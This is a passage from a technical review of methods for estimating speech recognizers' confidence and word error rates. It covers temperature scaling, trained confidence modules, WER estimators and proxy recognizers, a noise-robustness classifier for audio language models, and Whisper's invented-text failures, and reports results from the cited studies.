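A recognizer that is overconfident about some tokens can be underconfident about others. Beam search chooses the best whole sentence, so the transcript may contain a token that ranked second or third at its step. Jia and Van hamme point out that a token of rank $r$ can't have a probability above $1/r$, because $r - 1$ other tokens are at least as likely. A second-ranked token therefore never gets more than 0.5, even if the rest of the sentence makes it clearly right.

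### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature $\tau$, before the softmax:

$$p'_v = \frac{e^{s_v/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{s_u/\tau}}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and one below 1 sharpens it. With $\tau = 2$, for example, probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 become 0.81 and 0.19. To choose the temperature, a team runs the recognizer on recordings with reference transcripts, marks each word as right or wrong, and picks the value that best fits the confidence scores to these labels.

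Temperature scaling can repair confidence that is uniformly too high. It can't correct the transcript, because the order of the tokens at a step stays the same. If the speaker said "amoxicillin" and the recognizer ranked "pi" higher, "pi" still ranks higher at any temperature. The limit of $1/r$ also remains, so if second-ranked tokens in the transcript are right 80% of the time, no temperature can give them a confidence of 0.8.

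Temperature scaling can, however, change how words from different steps rank against each other. For the two steps with a top probability of 0.6, setting $\tau = 2$ lowers the score to 0.55 for the token with one rival and to 0.16 for the token with forty rivals. The less certain token now ranks lower, so temperature scaling can help find errors as well as improve calibration.

The 2021 benchmark by Oneață and colleagues shows how much. They trained a Transformer recognizer on audiobooks, scored its transcripts of TED talks, and fitted the temperature on separate TED talks. They also tried two methods that take more computation because they average several predictions. Dropout switches off random parts of the network on each run, and an ensemble combines separately trained recognizers. Both methods keep the transcript fixed and change only its token probabilities.

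With entropy as the token score, summed over each word, the AUROC was 77.6%. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, raised it to 83.5%, and also averaging 64 dropout runs raised it to 85.5%. A single weaker recognizer had an AUROC of 75.8%, and an ensemble of four reached 78.9% without temperature scaling and 81.6% with it. Dropout alone did not help these weaker recognizers. The recognizer is old, but the comparison still supports trying temperature scaling before repeated runs.

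### Trained confidence modules

A confidence module is a separate model that learns to predict whether each word is right. The recognizer itself stays unchanged. The module trains on the 1-or-0 word labels described earlier. For a label $z$ and a predicted confidence $\hat{c}$, the penalty is

$$L = -\big[\, z \ln \hat{c} + (1-z) \ln (1-\hat{c}) \,\big]$$

A wrong word with a confidence of 0.95 gets a penalty of 3.0, while the same word at 0.3 gets 0.36. If 70% of a group of similar words are right, giving them all a confidence of 0.7 minimizes the average penalty, so training pushes the module towards calibrated scores, at least on data like its training data.

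The labelled recordings shouldn't be the ones used to train the recognizer, because the recognizer makes unusually few errors on those. Jia and Van hamme train the recognizer on one part of an audiobook collection and the module on another.

The module of Qiu and colleagues takes as input the token and its position, the decoder's internal state, the encoder's description of the sound, the token's log probability and the four highest log probabilities at that step. Its output at the last token of a word is the word's confidence. On Google voice searches, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) for detecting errors was 0.280 for softmax confidence, 0.347 for a module trained on token labels and 0.466 for one trained on word labels. It reached 0.508 when the module could also compare up to eight candidate transcripts. The advantage was smaller on synthetic speech with rare place names,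 where the AUPR was 0.635 for softmax confidence and 0.700 for the best module. Word labels alone did not help there.

These inputs tie a module to one recognizer design. Jia and Van hamme built SR-CEM, short for score-rank confidence estimation module, to avoid this (July 2026). For each token it takes eight numbers that beam search has already produced:

- the token's score and its rank at that step
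- the total score of the tokens before it and the total score of those after it
- the four highest scores at that step

A network with one hidden layer of 64 units turns these numbers into a confidence score. It has about 600 parameters, trains in a few minutes on 20,000 utterances, and adds less than 0.1 milliseconds per utterance. The word-level version uses five numbers and leaves out the four highest scores.

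Jia and Van hamme tested SR-CEM on CHiME-6, a set of dinner party recordings with several people talking and kitchen noise. They trained the recognizer further on one part of CHiME-6, then trained SR-CEM on another.

| CHiME-6 | Softmax | SR-CEM |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, maximum calibration error | 24.69% | 7.51% |
| Tokens, ECE | 13.63% | 1.93% |
| Tokens, AUROC | 0.784 | 0.798 |
| Words, maximum calibration error | 23.59% | 7.46% |
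| Words, AUROC | 0.828 | 0.829 |

SR-CEM makes the scores much better calibrated but barely improves how well they separate correct output from errors. This is partly because most of the information still comes from the word's own score, the same probability that softmax confidence uses. On clean audiobooks, removing that score lowered the AUROC for words from 0.899 to 0.605, while removing the rank lowered it by only 0.001.

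Their test on noisy audiobooks is harder to use because the baseline for tokens is probably wrong. The ECE of softmax confidence is 95% for tokens but only 2.5% for words, even though each word score is the mean of its token scores.

SR-CEM also needs training data that resemble the recordings it will score. When the researchers trained it on audiobooks and tested it on volunteers' recordings, the maximum calibration error for tokens was 19.6%, compared with 34.8% for softmax. Training it on 20,000 utterances from the volunteers' recordings reduced that error to 6.7% and raised the AUROC for words from 0.778 to 0.891, compared with 0.792 for softmax. Matching data can therefore improve the ranking as well as the calibration. SR-CEM doesn't suit greedy decoding, which gives it less informative inputs.

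The approach that takes the most computation turns a whole recognizer into a confidence estimator. Aggarwal and colleagues copied Whisper and replaced the last layer of its decoder, which normally gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, with a layer that outputs one number between 0 and 1. The copy, C-Whisper, takes the audio and a finished transcript and scores all the tokens in one pass. The score of a word's last token is used as the word's score. They trained the decoder on about 1,700 hours of English speech from volunteers, with each word labeled right or wrong, and left the encoder unchanged.

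They then scored Whisper-large's transcripts of nine test sets. On CHiME-6, the AUROC was 0.694 for softmax confidence, 0.732 for a module like that of Qiu and colleagues, and 0.898 for the large version of C-Whisper. The AUPR for errors rose from 0.533 with softmax to 0.811. Even the small version, with 39 million parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.865. The large version also beat the other methods on French, Italian and Portuguese audiobooks, although its confidence training used only English. The improvement was smallest on European Parliament speeches, from 0.736 with softmax to 0.773.

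These figures can't show whether C-Whisper is better than SR-CEM, because the two studies used different recognizers with different errors. But they suggest that a model with its own access to the audio can find errors that aren't apparent from the original probabilities. Aggarwal and colleagues recalibrated every method's scores before computing the normalized cross-entropy and did not report an ECE, so we don't know how well calibrated the raw scores are.

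### Confidence under noise

A confidence threshold would still catch errors in noisy speech if confidence fell as fast as accuracy. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (September 2025) tested whether it does, using a medium-sized English version of Whisper on 400 sentences. The researchers added artificial noise with the spectrum and rhythm of speech, at signal-to-noise ratios from +10 to −18 decibels. At 0 decibels, speech and noise are equally strong, and at −10 the noise has ten times the power of the speech.

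The word error rate began to climb quickly below 0 decibels, but calibration stayed fairly stable until somewhere between −5 and −10 because the recognizer's confidence fell as its errors increased. In heavier noise, confidence no longer fell in step with accuracy. In the loudest noise, more than a fifth of all tokens were wrong but had a confidence of at least 0.7.

The researchers trained a small classifier to flag overconfident tokens and a second network to lower their scores by choosing a temperature above 1 for each one. The other tokens keep their scores.

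| Speech relative to noise | Confident wrong tokens, before | After | ECE, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 to +10 dB | 5.0% | 3.9% | 0.041 | 0.034 |
| 0 to +5 dB | 5.0% | 3.9% | 0.036 | 0.046 |
| −5 to 0 dB | 5.1% | 3.8% | 0.038 | 0.076 |
| −10 to −5 dB | 8.1% | 5.4% | 0.057 | 0.052 |
| −15 to −10 dB | 12.7% | 7.6% | 0.112 | 0.061 |
| −18 to −15 dB | 22.4% | 10.2% | 0.240 | 0.135 |

Across the method's full training range of −18 to −5 decibels, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.086 to 0.036. But calibration got worse between −5 and +5 decibels, and many real recordings would fall at the upper end of that range. Also, only about 30% of the tokens that the classifier flags as overconfident actually are.

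The correction hardly changed how well the scores separated right tokens from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of wrong tokens accepted equals the share of right tokens rejected. In heavy noise, it fell from 28.8% to 27.8%. Even in the mildest noise, it was about 25% for the uncorrected scores. Softmax confidence from this recognizer is therefore a mediocre error detector even when it is well calibrated. The results may also understate the problem, because the researchers removed obvious hallucinations before the analysis.

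Averages over all tokens can hide a high error rate among the most confident transcripts, which a safeguard would let through first. In *Boosting ASR Robustness via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Audio-Text Semantic Rewards*, Fang, Xie and Liu (2026) added random noise to audiobook recordings and picked the 100 utterances on which Whisper-Tiny, the smallest Whisper, was most confident. The WER on these was 83.61%, worse than on the full test set. In another experiment, with noise at 10 decibels, the WER on the full set was 45.06%.

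This is an extreme case, with a very small recognizer and 100 hand-picked utterances. Fang and colleagues don't give the formula for confidence or the noise level for this subset, so the 45% is only a rough comparison. They also don't explain the result. One possible reason is that when a recognizer gets stuck repeating a phrase, each repeat is easy to predict from the last, so the probabilities are high even though the inserted words raise the WER.

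Some methods also use confidence to train the recognizer further, adjusting it to each new recording by making its predictions more certain. One of them, SUTA, raised the WER on the same 100 utterances from 83.61% to 122.37%. Fang and colleagues' method instead rewards transcripts that match the sound according to a separate audio-text model, and it lowered the WER to 45.17%.

Laptev and Ginsburg, by contrast, report that error detection improves as noise increases, and suggest that the recognizer is less certain when it makes these errors. But they measured detection with the AUPR for errors, which rises anyway when errors become more common, so their result is weak evidence that the scores became more informative.

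A recognizer's raw confidence scores can be close to its actual accuracy, at least on familiar speech. *Earlybird* (2026) describes a 29-million-parameter recognizer that outputs words while the person is still speaking. Words with a raw confidence of 0.9 or more were right 91% to 96% of the time, and the expected calibration error (ECE) for words the speaker hadn't finished was between 3.7 and 5.5 percentage points. The ECE rose to 8.8 points on spoken commands from outside the training domain. A team should therefore measure its own recognizer's raw scores before assuming they need correction.

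### What each method needs

| Method | Access | Labelled recordings | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token probability | Token probabilities | None | Almost none |
| Normalized entropy | Full distribution at each step | None | Almost none |
| Temperature scaling | Full distribution at each step | A separate set to fit the temperature | Almost none |
| Dropout | The network itself | None | 64 runs in the 2021 benchmark |
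| SR-CEM | Scores and ranks from beam search | 20,000 utterances for the volunteers' recordings | Under 0.1 ms per utterance |
| Module of Qiu and colleagues | Internal states, probabilities and candidate transcripts | A large transcribed collection | A small extra network |
| C-Whisper | Audio and transcript | About 1,700 hours | A second recognizer |

Even the methods that need no labels require some transcribed recordings to set a threshold. None of the methods in the table scores words that the recognizer left out.

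Customers of a commercial service usually can't see the full distribution or the internal states. Many services do return a confidence for each word, but its usefulness varies widely. In *OpenWER*, Kuhn and Zimmermann (2026) transcribed 1,000 short English clips with ten recognizers, most of them commercial, in December 2024. Among the nine that returned word confidences, the correlation between confidence and correctness ranged from 0.107 for IBM to 0.517 for Whisper, with Amazon at 0.148, Google at 0.278 and Speechmatics at 0.446.

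The correlation can be low even when every wrong word scores below every right one, if the scores of the right words vary a lot. Differences in error rates don't explain why the correlations differ between services. Microsoft and Whisper had nearly the same WER, 12.7% and 12.9%, but correlations of 0.179 and 0.517. Kuhn and Zimmermann present the figures as an illustration rather than a ranking of vendors, and the services may have changed since 2024. Customers can test a vendor's scores on their own transcribed recordings and recalibrate the scores with an order-preserving curve.

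C-Whisper is the only method in the table that works when the vendor returns only text. Aggarwal and colleagues tried it on transcripts from an unnamed company's service without further training. On the harder audiobooks, the large version had an AUROC of 0.938, compared with 0.862 for the company's own word confidences, and an AUPR for errors of 0.747, compared with 0.510. The small version did worse than the company's scores, with an AUROC of 0.821. These results cover one service and one set of read speech, so they don't establish that the approach works for phone calls or clinics. The customer also has to keep the audio and run a large recognizer of its own, and could then compare that recognizer's transcript with the vendor's as well.

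## Estimating the error rate from outside the recognizer

A customer of a service that returns only text still has the recording and the transcript. An estimator can use the text alone, the sound alone or both, or it can run a second recognizer and compare the two transcripts. Most of these estimators predict the WER of a whole utterance rather than scoring single words. The choice of input limits what an estimator can detect, however much it is trained. One that uses only the text can't detect that the words don't match the sound.

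### Measurements chosen by hand

Early estimators reduced each utterance to a list of measurements and learned how these relate to the WER. Negri and colleagues could take 52 such measurements without access to the recognizer's internals. Sixteen describe the sound as a whole, such as its length and loudness. Ten describe the text, such as the share of numbers in it and how predictable the wording is under a language model. The other 26 describe speech and silence separately. For these, a program aligns the transcript with the audio and measures, for instance, the number of words per second, the length of the pauses and how loud the words are compared with the noise.

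The training label was the true WER of each utterance, so people first had to transcribe 1,118 utterances from TED talks. The estimates were only somewhat better than guessing the average. One likely reason is that most of the measurements describe how hard an utterance is to transcribe, and a recognizer may get a hard utterance right or an easy one wrong.

In 2018, Ali and Renals added a second recognizer that output characters instead of words. Their estimator, e-WER, used disagreements between the two outputs. Over 1,400 sentences, e-WER's RMSE was 16.9 points with numbers from inside the main recognizer and 35.0 points without them.

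Surprisingly, removing the internal numbers hardly worsened the estimated number of errors, which was off by an average of 1.9 per sentence instead of 1.7. The estimated number of spoken words was off by 2.3 instead of 1.7. Much of the loss of accuracy in the WER estimate probably comes from dividing one estimate by the other, especially in short sentences. If a speaker says four words and the recognizer gets one wrong, the WER is 25%. An estimator that predicts two errors in two words is off by only one error and two words, but its WER estimate is 100%.

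### Averaged sound and averaged text

Later estimators use pretrained networks in place of hand-picked measurements. In Fe-WER, which Park, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Word Error Rate Estimation Using Self-Supervised Representations for Speech and Text*, describe, a speech network called HuBERT turns the recording into a series of vectors, and a text network called XLM-R does the same for the transcript. Fe-WER averages each series into one vector of 1,024 numbers, joins the two, and passes them to a small network $g$ that outputs a WER between 0 and 100%:

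$$\widehat{\text{WER}} = g\left(\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t \; ; \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k\right]\right)$$

Here $h_t$ are the $T$ speech vectors and $e_k$ the $K$ text vectors. Only $g$ needs training. The labels come from transcribing about 200 hours of TED talks with Whisper and comparing the output with the reference transcripts.

On 842 held-out segments, Fe-WER's estimates had an RMSE of 9.2 points and a correlation of 0.89 with the true WER. Estimates based on Whisper's own average token probability had an RMSE of 25.5 points and a correlation of 0.69. The RMSE comparison is unfair because nobody had fitted the token probabilities to the WER scale, but Fe-WER also had the higher correlation, which doesn't depend on the scale. Fe-WER processed almost an hour and a half of speech in 5.4 seconds on one graphics card.

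Fe-WER is weak at both ends of the scale. The true WERs were most often below 2%, but the estimates were most often between 4% and 8%, probably because the output function approaches zero without reaching it. This makes it hard to pick out perfect transcripts. Above 20%, the estimates tended to be too low, and many of these transcripts had three or more inserted words in a row. Park and colleagues suggest that Fe-WER counts such a run as a single insertion. Averaging probably also hides small errors. In a 17-word sentence, the average length here, replacing "150" with "15" can change the text vector only slightly because both numbers fit the sentence.

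Fe-WER also learns patterns specific to the recognizer whose transcripts it trains on. *Automatic Speech Recognition System-Independent Word Error Rate Estimation* (Park, Chen and Hain, 2024) trained it on Whisper's transcripts and applied it to those of wav2vec 2.0, a recognizer with a different design. The correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.65. On recordings of business meetings, the correlation averaged 0.57 and the RMSE averaged 36 points across five recognizers.

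SIWE instead trains on artificial errors. A program takes a reference transcript, deletes some words at random, replaces others with similar-sounding words, such as "brief" for "grief", and inserts words that are likely at that point according to a simple language model. It repeats this for target WERs from 10% to 100%. This requires reference transcripts but no recognizer. The errors can be crude: in the paper's example, a phrase about a September morning becomes "on the one talking of eleventh down two gunned and". Current recognizers usually make more fluent mistakes, which an estimator trained on gibberish may not learn to catch.

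| Test recordings, averaged over five recognizers | Fe-WER trained on Whisper | Best Fe-WER | SIWE without likely insertions | SIWE with likely insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED talks | 13.5 | 11.8 | 14.0 | 13.0 |
| Business meetings | 36.2 | 32.9 | 28.2 | 29.0 |
| Phone calls | 35.8 | 32.1 | 26.5 | 28.8 |
| Read newspaper text | 27.3 | 11.6 | 21.8 | 25.5 |

The numbers are RMSEs in percentage points. "Best Fe-WER" is the best of five versions, each trained on a different recognizer's transcripts of TED talks. SIWE helps most on conversations, but an RMSE of 26 points is still far too large for deciding whether to trust a single utterance.

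The result also depends on how many errors the training transcripts contain. On recordings of newspaper text, where the true average WER was 11%, SIWE's RMSE was 10.9 points when the artificial WERs ranged from 2% to 20% and 45.9 points when they ranged from 82% to 100%. For phone calls, where the true average was 44%, the best range was 42% to 60%. The estimator therefore partly learns the typical WER of its training data, so a team that wants good estimates has to know roughly how bad its transcripts are before training it.

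### Text without sound

Some estimators use only the transcript, without any audio. One is NoRefER (2023), a language model that its developers fine-tuned to score transcripts. *On the Robust Approximation of ASR Metrics* (Waheed, Atwany and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a Siamese network, meaning that the same model processes two transcripts so that their scores can be compared. The fine-tuning used recognizers' transcripts and contrastive learning, which pushes the scores of better and worse examples apart. The training labels therefore show which of two transcripts is better, and no one has to provide a WER for each. The 2025 paper reports that NoRefER's scores correlate highly with the usual error measures and can help combine the output of several recognizers.

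A text-only scorer gives the same text the same score whatever the recording contains, so it can't catch "15" in place of "150" or a fluent sentence that nobody spoke. It can also give a poor score to a faithful transcript of someone who stammers or breaks off in mid-sentence, because the transcript looks like a bad one. Text-only scoring is useful for finding garbled output, but it can't be the only safeguard for doses or commands.

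READ, from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Read What You Hear*, goes back to the sound by turning the task around. Instead of asking how likely the text is, it measures how likely the recording would be if someone had spoken that text. The measurement comes from a speech synthesis model that predicts speech tokens, which are codes for short slices of sound. For speech tokens $a_1, \dots, a_T$ and a transcript $y$, the likelihood is

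$$\log P(a \mid y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, y)$$

If the transcript has "fifteen" where the speaker said "fifty", the speech tokens at the end of that word should be less likely than they would be with the right text. READ needs no training labels because it uses an existing synthesis model. Using it to improve transcripts reduced the error rate by up to 20% in relative terms, with particularly large gains on noisy speech.

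That result shows that READ can help find a better transcript of the same recording. But deciding whether a transcript is good enough requires scores that are comparable across recordings. An unusual voice or a bad microphone probably makes the sound less likely under any transcript, so a single threshold for all recordings might work poorly.

### Agreement with a second recognizer

Another way to check a transcript is to have a stronger recognizer transcribe the same recording. Waheed and colleagues call this recognizer the proxy and compute the WER as if its transcript were the reference. They add a second signal from SONAR, a model that maps both speech and text to vectors in the same space. If $u$ is the vector of the recording and $v$ that of the transcript, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

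$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

A combination of decision-tree models then predicts the number of word errors from these two inputs. The models are trained on the true number of errors. The researchers ran about 40 recognizers on 1,000 clips from each of 14 datasets. They trained the estimator for each recognizer on nine datasets and tested it on the others, which included medical consultations and air traffic control.

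Nearly all the useful information comes from the proxy. In a test on familiar data, the predicted number of errors per utterance was off by 1.03 on average, compared with 1.04 without the similarity and 3.13 without the proxy. The similarity helps a little when the proxy is poor, reducing the average miss from 2.23 errors to 2.03 with a proxy that gets about half of all words wrong. Using five good proxies instead of one reduced the average miss from 1.03 to 0.93. The method needs few labels, since 1,000 training examples worked about as well as 10,000. But choosing the proxy also takes reference transcripts, because the researchers ranked all the recognizers by average performance to pick it.

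The abstract claims that the estimates are always within single digits of the true error rate, but the paper's own results contradict this:

| Recognizer | Recordings | True WER | Estimated WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | Medical consultations | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| Canary-1b | Accented parliamentary speeches | 23.2% | 12.1% |
| Parakeet RNNT 1.1b | Air traffic control | 27.3% | 37.6% |
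| SpeechLLM-1.5B | Accented parliamentary speeches | 157.0% | 59.3% |

The gap for Canary-1b is 11.1 points, not 1.1 as the text states. Many of the other estimates are within a few points, but on the medical consultations, the estimates for all ten Whisper and Distil-Whisper models were 3.4 to 6.7 points too low. Distil-Whisper is a family of smaller recognizers trained on Whisper's transcripts.

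Estimates can be too low when the recognizer and the proxy make the same errors, since the comparison then counts those errors as correct words. They can be too high when the proxy is wrong and the recognizer is right, which may have happened with air traffic control speech. The paper doesn't test either explanation.

Shared errors can go unnoticed even when the WER estimate is accurate on average. Suppose two recognizers each get 10% of the words wrong. If their errors are independent and never identical, they disagree on 19% of the words, and those words include every error. Now suppose that half of each recognizer's errors are identical to the other's and the rest fall on different words. The recognizers then disagree on only 10% of the words, which equals the true WER, but an editor who checks only the disagreements would miss half of each recognizer's errors.

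Recognizers with a common origin may be especially prone to this. Yu and Kang (2026), in *Best-of-N TTS Evaluation is Confounded by ASR Family Alignment*, found a related effect with synthetic speech. A synthesizer produced three versions of each sentence. One recognizer picked the version whose transcript came closest to the intended text, and another measured the WER of the picks. If every pick had been the best of the three, the WER measured by Whisper would have fallen from 2.04% to 1.42%. Picks by a large Distil-Whisper achieved 26.0% of that improvement, while picks by a wav2vec 2.0 model achieved 7.9%. When a larger wav2vec 2.0 model measured the WER instead, Distil-Whisper's picks achieved 18.2% of the possible improvement and the smaller wav2vec 2.0 model's picks achieved 26.1%.

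The evidence is limited to one synthesizer and one dataset, and the differences in WER are around a tenth of a percentage point or less. When WER was measured with Whisper, a small Distil-Whisper's picks achieved none of the possible improvement. In a separate comparison, the same Distil-Whisper and a medium-sized Whisper tended to rank sets of picks in opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.52, although their encoders produce very similar representations. Yu and Kang also didn't measure whether related recognizers make identical errors on human speech. Shared lineage is therefore a reason to suspect that two recognizers will agree, but it doesn't establish that they will.

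The proxy rule of Waheed and colleagues excludes only the recognizer under test, so one Whisper model can check another. The rule of Lathouwers and colleagues for children's read speech also compares two versions of Whisper, but the text the child was reading provides an independent check. Without such a text, it is safer to choose a proxy from another model family and to measure on some transcribed recordings how often both recognizers make the same error. Independence also matters for detecting altered audio, since an attack that fools both recognizers in the same way produces no disagreement.

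### Judging the sound before transcription

Speech-quality predictors use only the recording, without a transcript or a clean copy of the sound. DNSMOS and NISQA estimate how human listeners would rate the recording's quality, and TorchAudio-SQUIM can estimate how intelligible the speech is. These predictors can reveal a bad connection, but they give a recording the same score whichever recognizer transcribes it, and attackers can target them too.

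Apple researchers tested how well such scores predict transcription errors, and built a predictor for specific audio language models. In their September 2026 study, Javadi, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You*, label each recording by how well a particular model can transcribe it. They start with a clean utterance $x$ and an interfering sound $n$ and mix the two at different signal-to-noise ratios. The critical ratio for a WER limit $\tau$ is the lowest ratio $s$ at which the model's transcript stays within the limit:

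$$s_\tau(x, n) = \min \{\, s : \text{WER}(x, n, s) \le \tau \,\}$$

A program finds this ratio by repeatedly halving the range between −20 and 30 decibels, transcribing the mixture each time, until it is within half a decibel. It does so for limits of 0%, 10% and 30%, which separate four classes:

| Class | WER |
|---|---|
| Reliable | 0% |
| Minor degradation | Above 0%, up to 10% |
| Moderate degradation | Above 10%, up to 30% |
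| Severe degradation | Above 30% |

Suppose the critical ratios for one sentence and one recording of traffic are 12, 7 and 1 decibels. The mixture then belongs to the "minor" class at 9 decibels and to the "severe" class at −4. The same sentence mixed with music may have quite different critical ratios. During training, the program picks new mixing ratios within the ranges set by the critical ratios and assigns the class without transcribing the mixture again. This assumes that more noise always means more errors, which is only roughly true.

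The classifier uses the model's own audio encoder, which stays unchanged. The encoder produces a vector $h_t$ for each moment of the recording. The classifier learns how much weight to give each moment and adds up the weighted vectors:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{w \cdot h_t + b}}{\sum_{u} e^{w \cdot h_u + b}} \qquad\quad h = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

Two further layers turn $h$ into one of the four classes. For Qwen2-Audio, an audio language model from 2024, the classifier has about 330,000 parameters, compared with 637 million in the encoder. The classifier predicts the class before the language model produces any words, so a voice assistant can ask the speaker to repeat a request instead of answering the wrong question.

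The in-domain test used audiobooks with held-out noise, music and simulated room echo. The cross-domain test used a different speaker, city noise and the echo of real rooms. The main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores of the four classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The F1 of a class is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. Each cell below gives the in-domain result, then the cross-domain result, in percent.

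| Predictor | Qwen2-Audio | Phi-4-Multimodal | MOSS-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact signal-to-noise ratio | 57.93 / 51.59 | 60.72 / 54.39 | 55.43 / 51.99 |
| DNSMOS | 39.74 / 41.76 | 38.14 / 41.05 | 38.70 / 42.17 |
| NISQA | 45.74 / 45.87 | 52.46 / 48.97 | 56.12 / 53.04 |
| TorchAudio-SQUIM | 57.52 / 55.04 | 57.92 / 54.96 | 62.32 / 63.59 |
| Mean token probability | 66.23 / 66.16 | 80.80 / 79.75 | 73.47 / 74.93 |
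| Mean token entropy | 66.73 / 61.47 | 81.93 / 79.46 | 74.83 / 76.77 |
| Fe-WER | 70.77 / 64.67 | 75.44 / 70.47 | 72.32 / 69.19 |
| Classifier on the audio encoder | 81.10 / 78.09 | 87.01 / 83.54 | 82.97 / 81.60 |

Even the exact signal-to-noise ratio, which is unknown for real recordings, predicts the class poorly, because some sentences can be transcribed accurately in much more noise than others. The speech-quality predictors mostly do no better. The encoder classifier is best throughout, but its lead depends on the model. For Phi-4 on unfamiliar recordings, it is less than 4 points ahead of the mean token probability, which takes almost no extra computation once the transcript exists. Token probability also beats Fe-WER for both Phi-4 and MOSS.

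The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, which was trained directly on the four classes, whereas Fe-WER was trained to predict a WER. The researchers converted Fe-WER's predictions into classes using fixed limits that they didn't fit to its output, although they did fit thresholds for the single-number scores. They also left out trained confidence methods such as C-Whisper.

Of the clips that a model could transcribe perfectly, the classifier recognized 99.5% for Qwen2-Audio, 98.9% for Phi-4 and 98.6% for MOSS, so few would lead to a needless request to repeat. Most of its mistakes were between neighbouring classes, especially "minor" and "moderate".

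The test recordings are tidier than real ones, however. The researchers dropped utterances on which the model had a WER of 5% or more without noise, and they excluded mixtures close to the border between two classes. They also dropped cases where two critical ratios were less than a decibel apart. Many voice commands have fewer than ten words, and this last rule should remove most utterances that short. A single error in them raises the WER from 0% to above 10%, so the critical ratios for those two limits coincide.

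Background noise, music and reverberation caused all the damage to the recordings in the study. The classifier's training data therefore included no deliberate attacks and few clear recordings that the model mistranscribes because of an accent or a rare drug name. The classifier runs before there is a transcript, so it also can't catch mistakes that the language model introduces.

Unlike a speech-quality score, the classes are specific to one model, so the researchers tested whether labels made with one model could train a classifier for another. This worked well between Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4. For MOSS, accuracy was 9.7 points lower with Qwen2-Audio's labels than with MOSS's own, and 12.9 points lower with Phi-4's. They then measured MOSS on 5% of the utterance-noise pairs and shifted the borrowed critical ratios by the typical difference. This reduced the losses to 1.7 and 2.1 points, so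 a team that changes its model may not have to redo all the labels.

### Asking the model itself

An audio language model can also answer questions about a recording, so one could ask it whether it will transcribe the recording correctly. Javadi and colleagues tried this with Qwen2-Audio on speech with varying amounts of noise. They defined a reliable transcription as one with a WER of 0% and told the model to answer "Yes" or "No" without transcribing the recording first. In a separate run, they had it transcribe the same audio and measured the WER.

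The model usually answered that its transcription would be reliable, often even when its WER was high. Its answers improved only modestly when the researchers gave it one reliable and one unreliable recording as examples before each question and took the majority of five answers. The classifier shows that the encoder's output contains enough information to predict many of the failures, but the model's answers don't reflect it.

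This was a hard version of the task, because the model had to predict the accuracy of a transcript it hadn't yet produced. Qwen2-Audio is also two years old. The experiment didn't test whether a newer model could judge a finished transcript when given the recording again.

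## Catching invented text and missing words

Word-level confidence scores are especially likely to miss sentences that nobody spoke and words that the recognizer left out. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a recording in which a speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper transcribed this with small mistakes and then added a sentence about combining softened butter in a large mixing bowl.

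An invented sentence can have high confidence because each word makes the next one more likely. The probability may dip at the first invented word, where the transcript could have ended, but a threshold would then flag only that word. Missing words get no score because they aren't in the transcript.

### Invented sentences in recorded speech

Koenecke and colleagues ran 13,140 short interview recordings through OpenAI's Whisper service twice, in April and May 2023. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Invented text tends to change from one run to the next, so they looked for recordings whose two transcripts differed by several tokens and were longer than the reference transcript. After checking these by hand, they counted 187 recordings, or 1.4%, with a hallucination in at least one run. The true share was probably higher, because this method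 misses invented text that is the same in both runs.

The 187 recordings produced 312 transcripts with invented text, and 38% of these contained content the researchers classed as harmful. Violent, sexual or stereotyping content appeared in 19%, made-up names, relationships or illnesses in 13%, and text that imitates a video host or points to a website in 8%. In one transcript, a story about a boy and an umbrella turns into an account of him killing people. Koenecke and colleagues warn that such text could end up in court records or patients' notes, but they classified only the wording and did not study how it affected any speaker.

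Long pauses seem to be one cause of hallucinations, which occurred in 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. On average, 41% of a recording from a speaker with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% for the other speakers.

In spring 2023, 312 of 374 runs on the 187 recordings produced invented text. When the researchers sent the recordings again in December, only 12 of the 187 did. The drop is unlikely to be chance and probably came from OpenAI's update to Whisper in late November. The 1.4% figure therefore applies to a version of the service that has since been replaced.

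Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI produced no comparable text on the 187 recordings. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had picked these recordings because Whisper failed on them, and the other services might fail on different ones. Newer recognizers from other companies do invent text. In tests for *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio and three other recognizers wrote text for 25% to 36% of a set of noise recordings.

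The rate also depends on the recording's length. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) reports an invented sentence in 4 of 16 transcripts (25%), but each transcript covered a whole conversation. If each ten-second segment independently had a 1.4% chance of containing invented text, about 25% of recordings lasting three minutes and twenty seconds would contain some.

### Recordings with no speech

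A recording without speech should produce an empty transcript, so researchers can count invented text without judging each output. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 clips of noise, silence, animals, machines and other sounds. It produced words or numbers for 40.3% of them. In a smaller test, they cut or joined 200 sounds to fixed lengths. The share with invented text was 52.1% at one second, 11.6% at ten seconds and 62.3% at thirty seconds, so the mix of clip lengths alone can change the result considerably.

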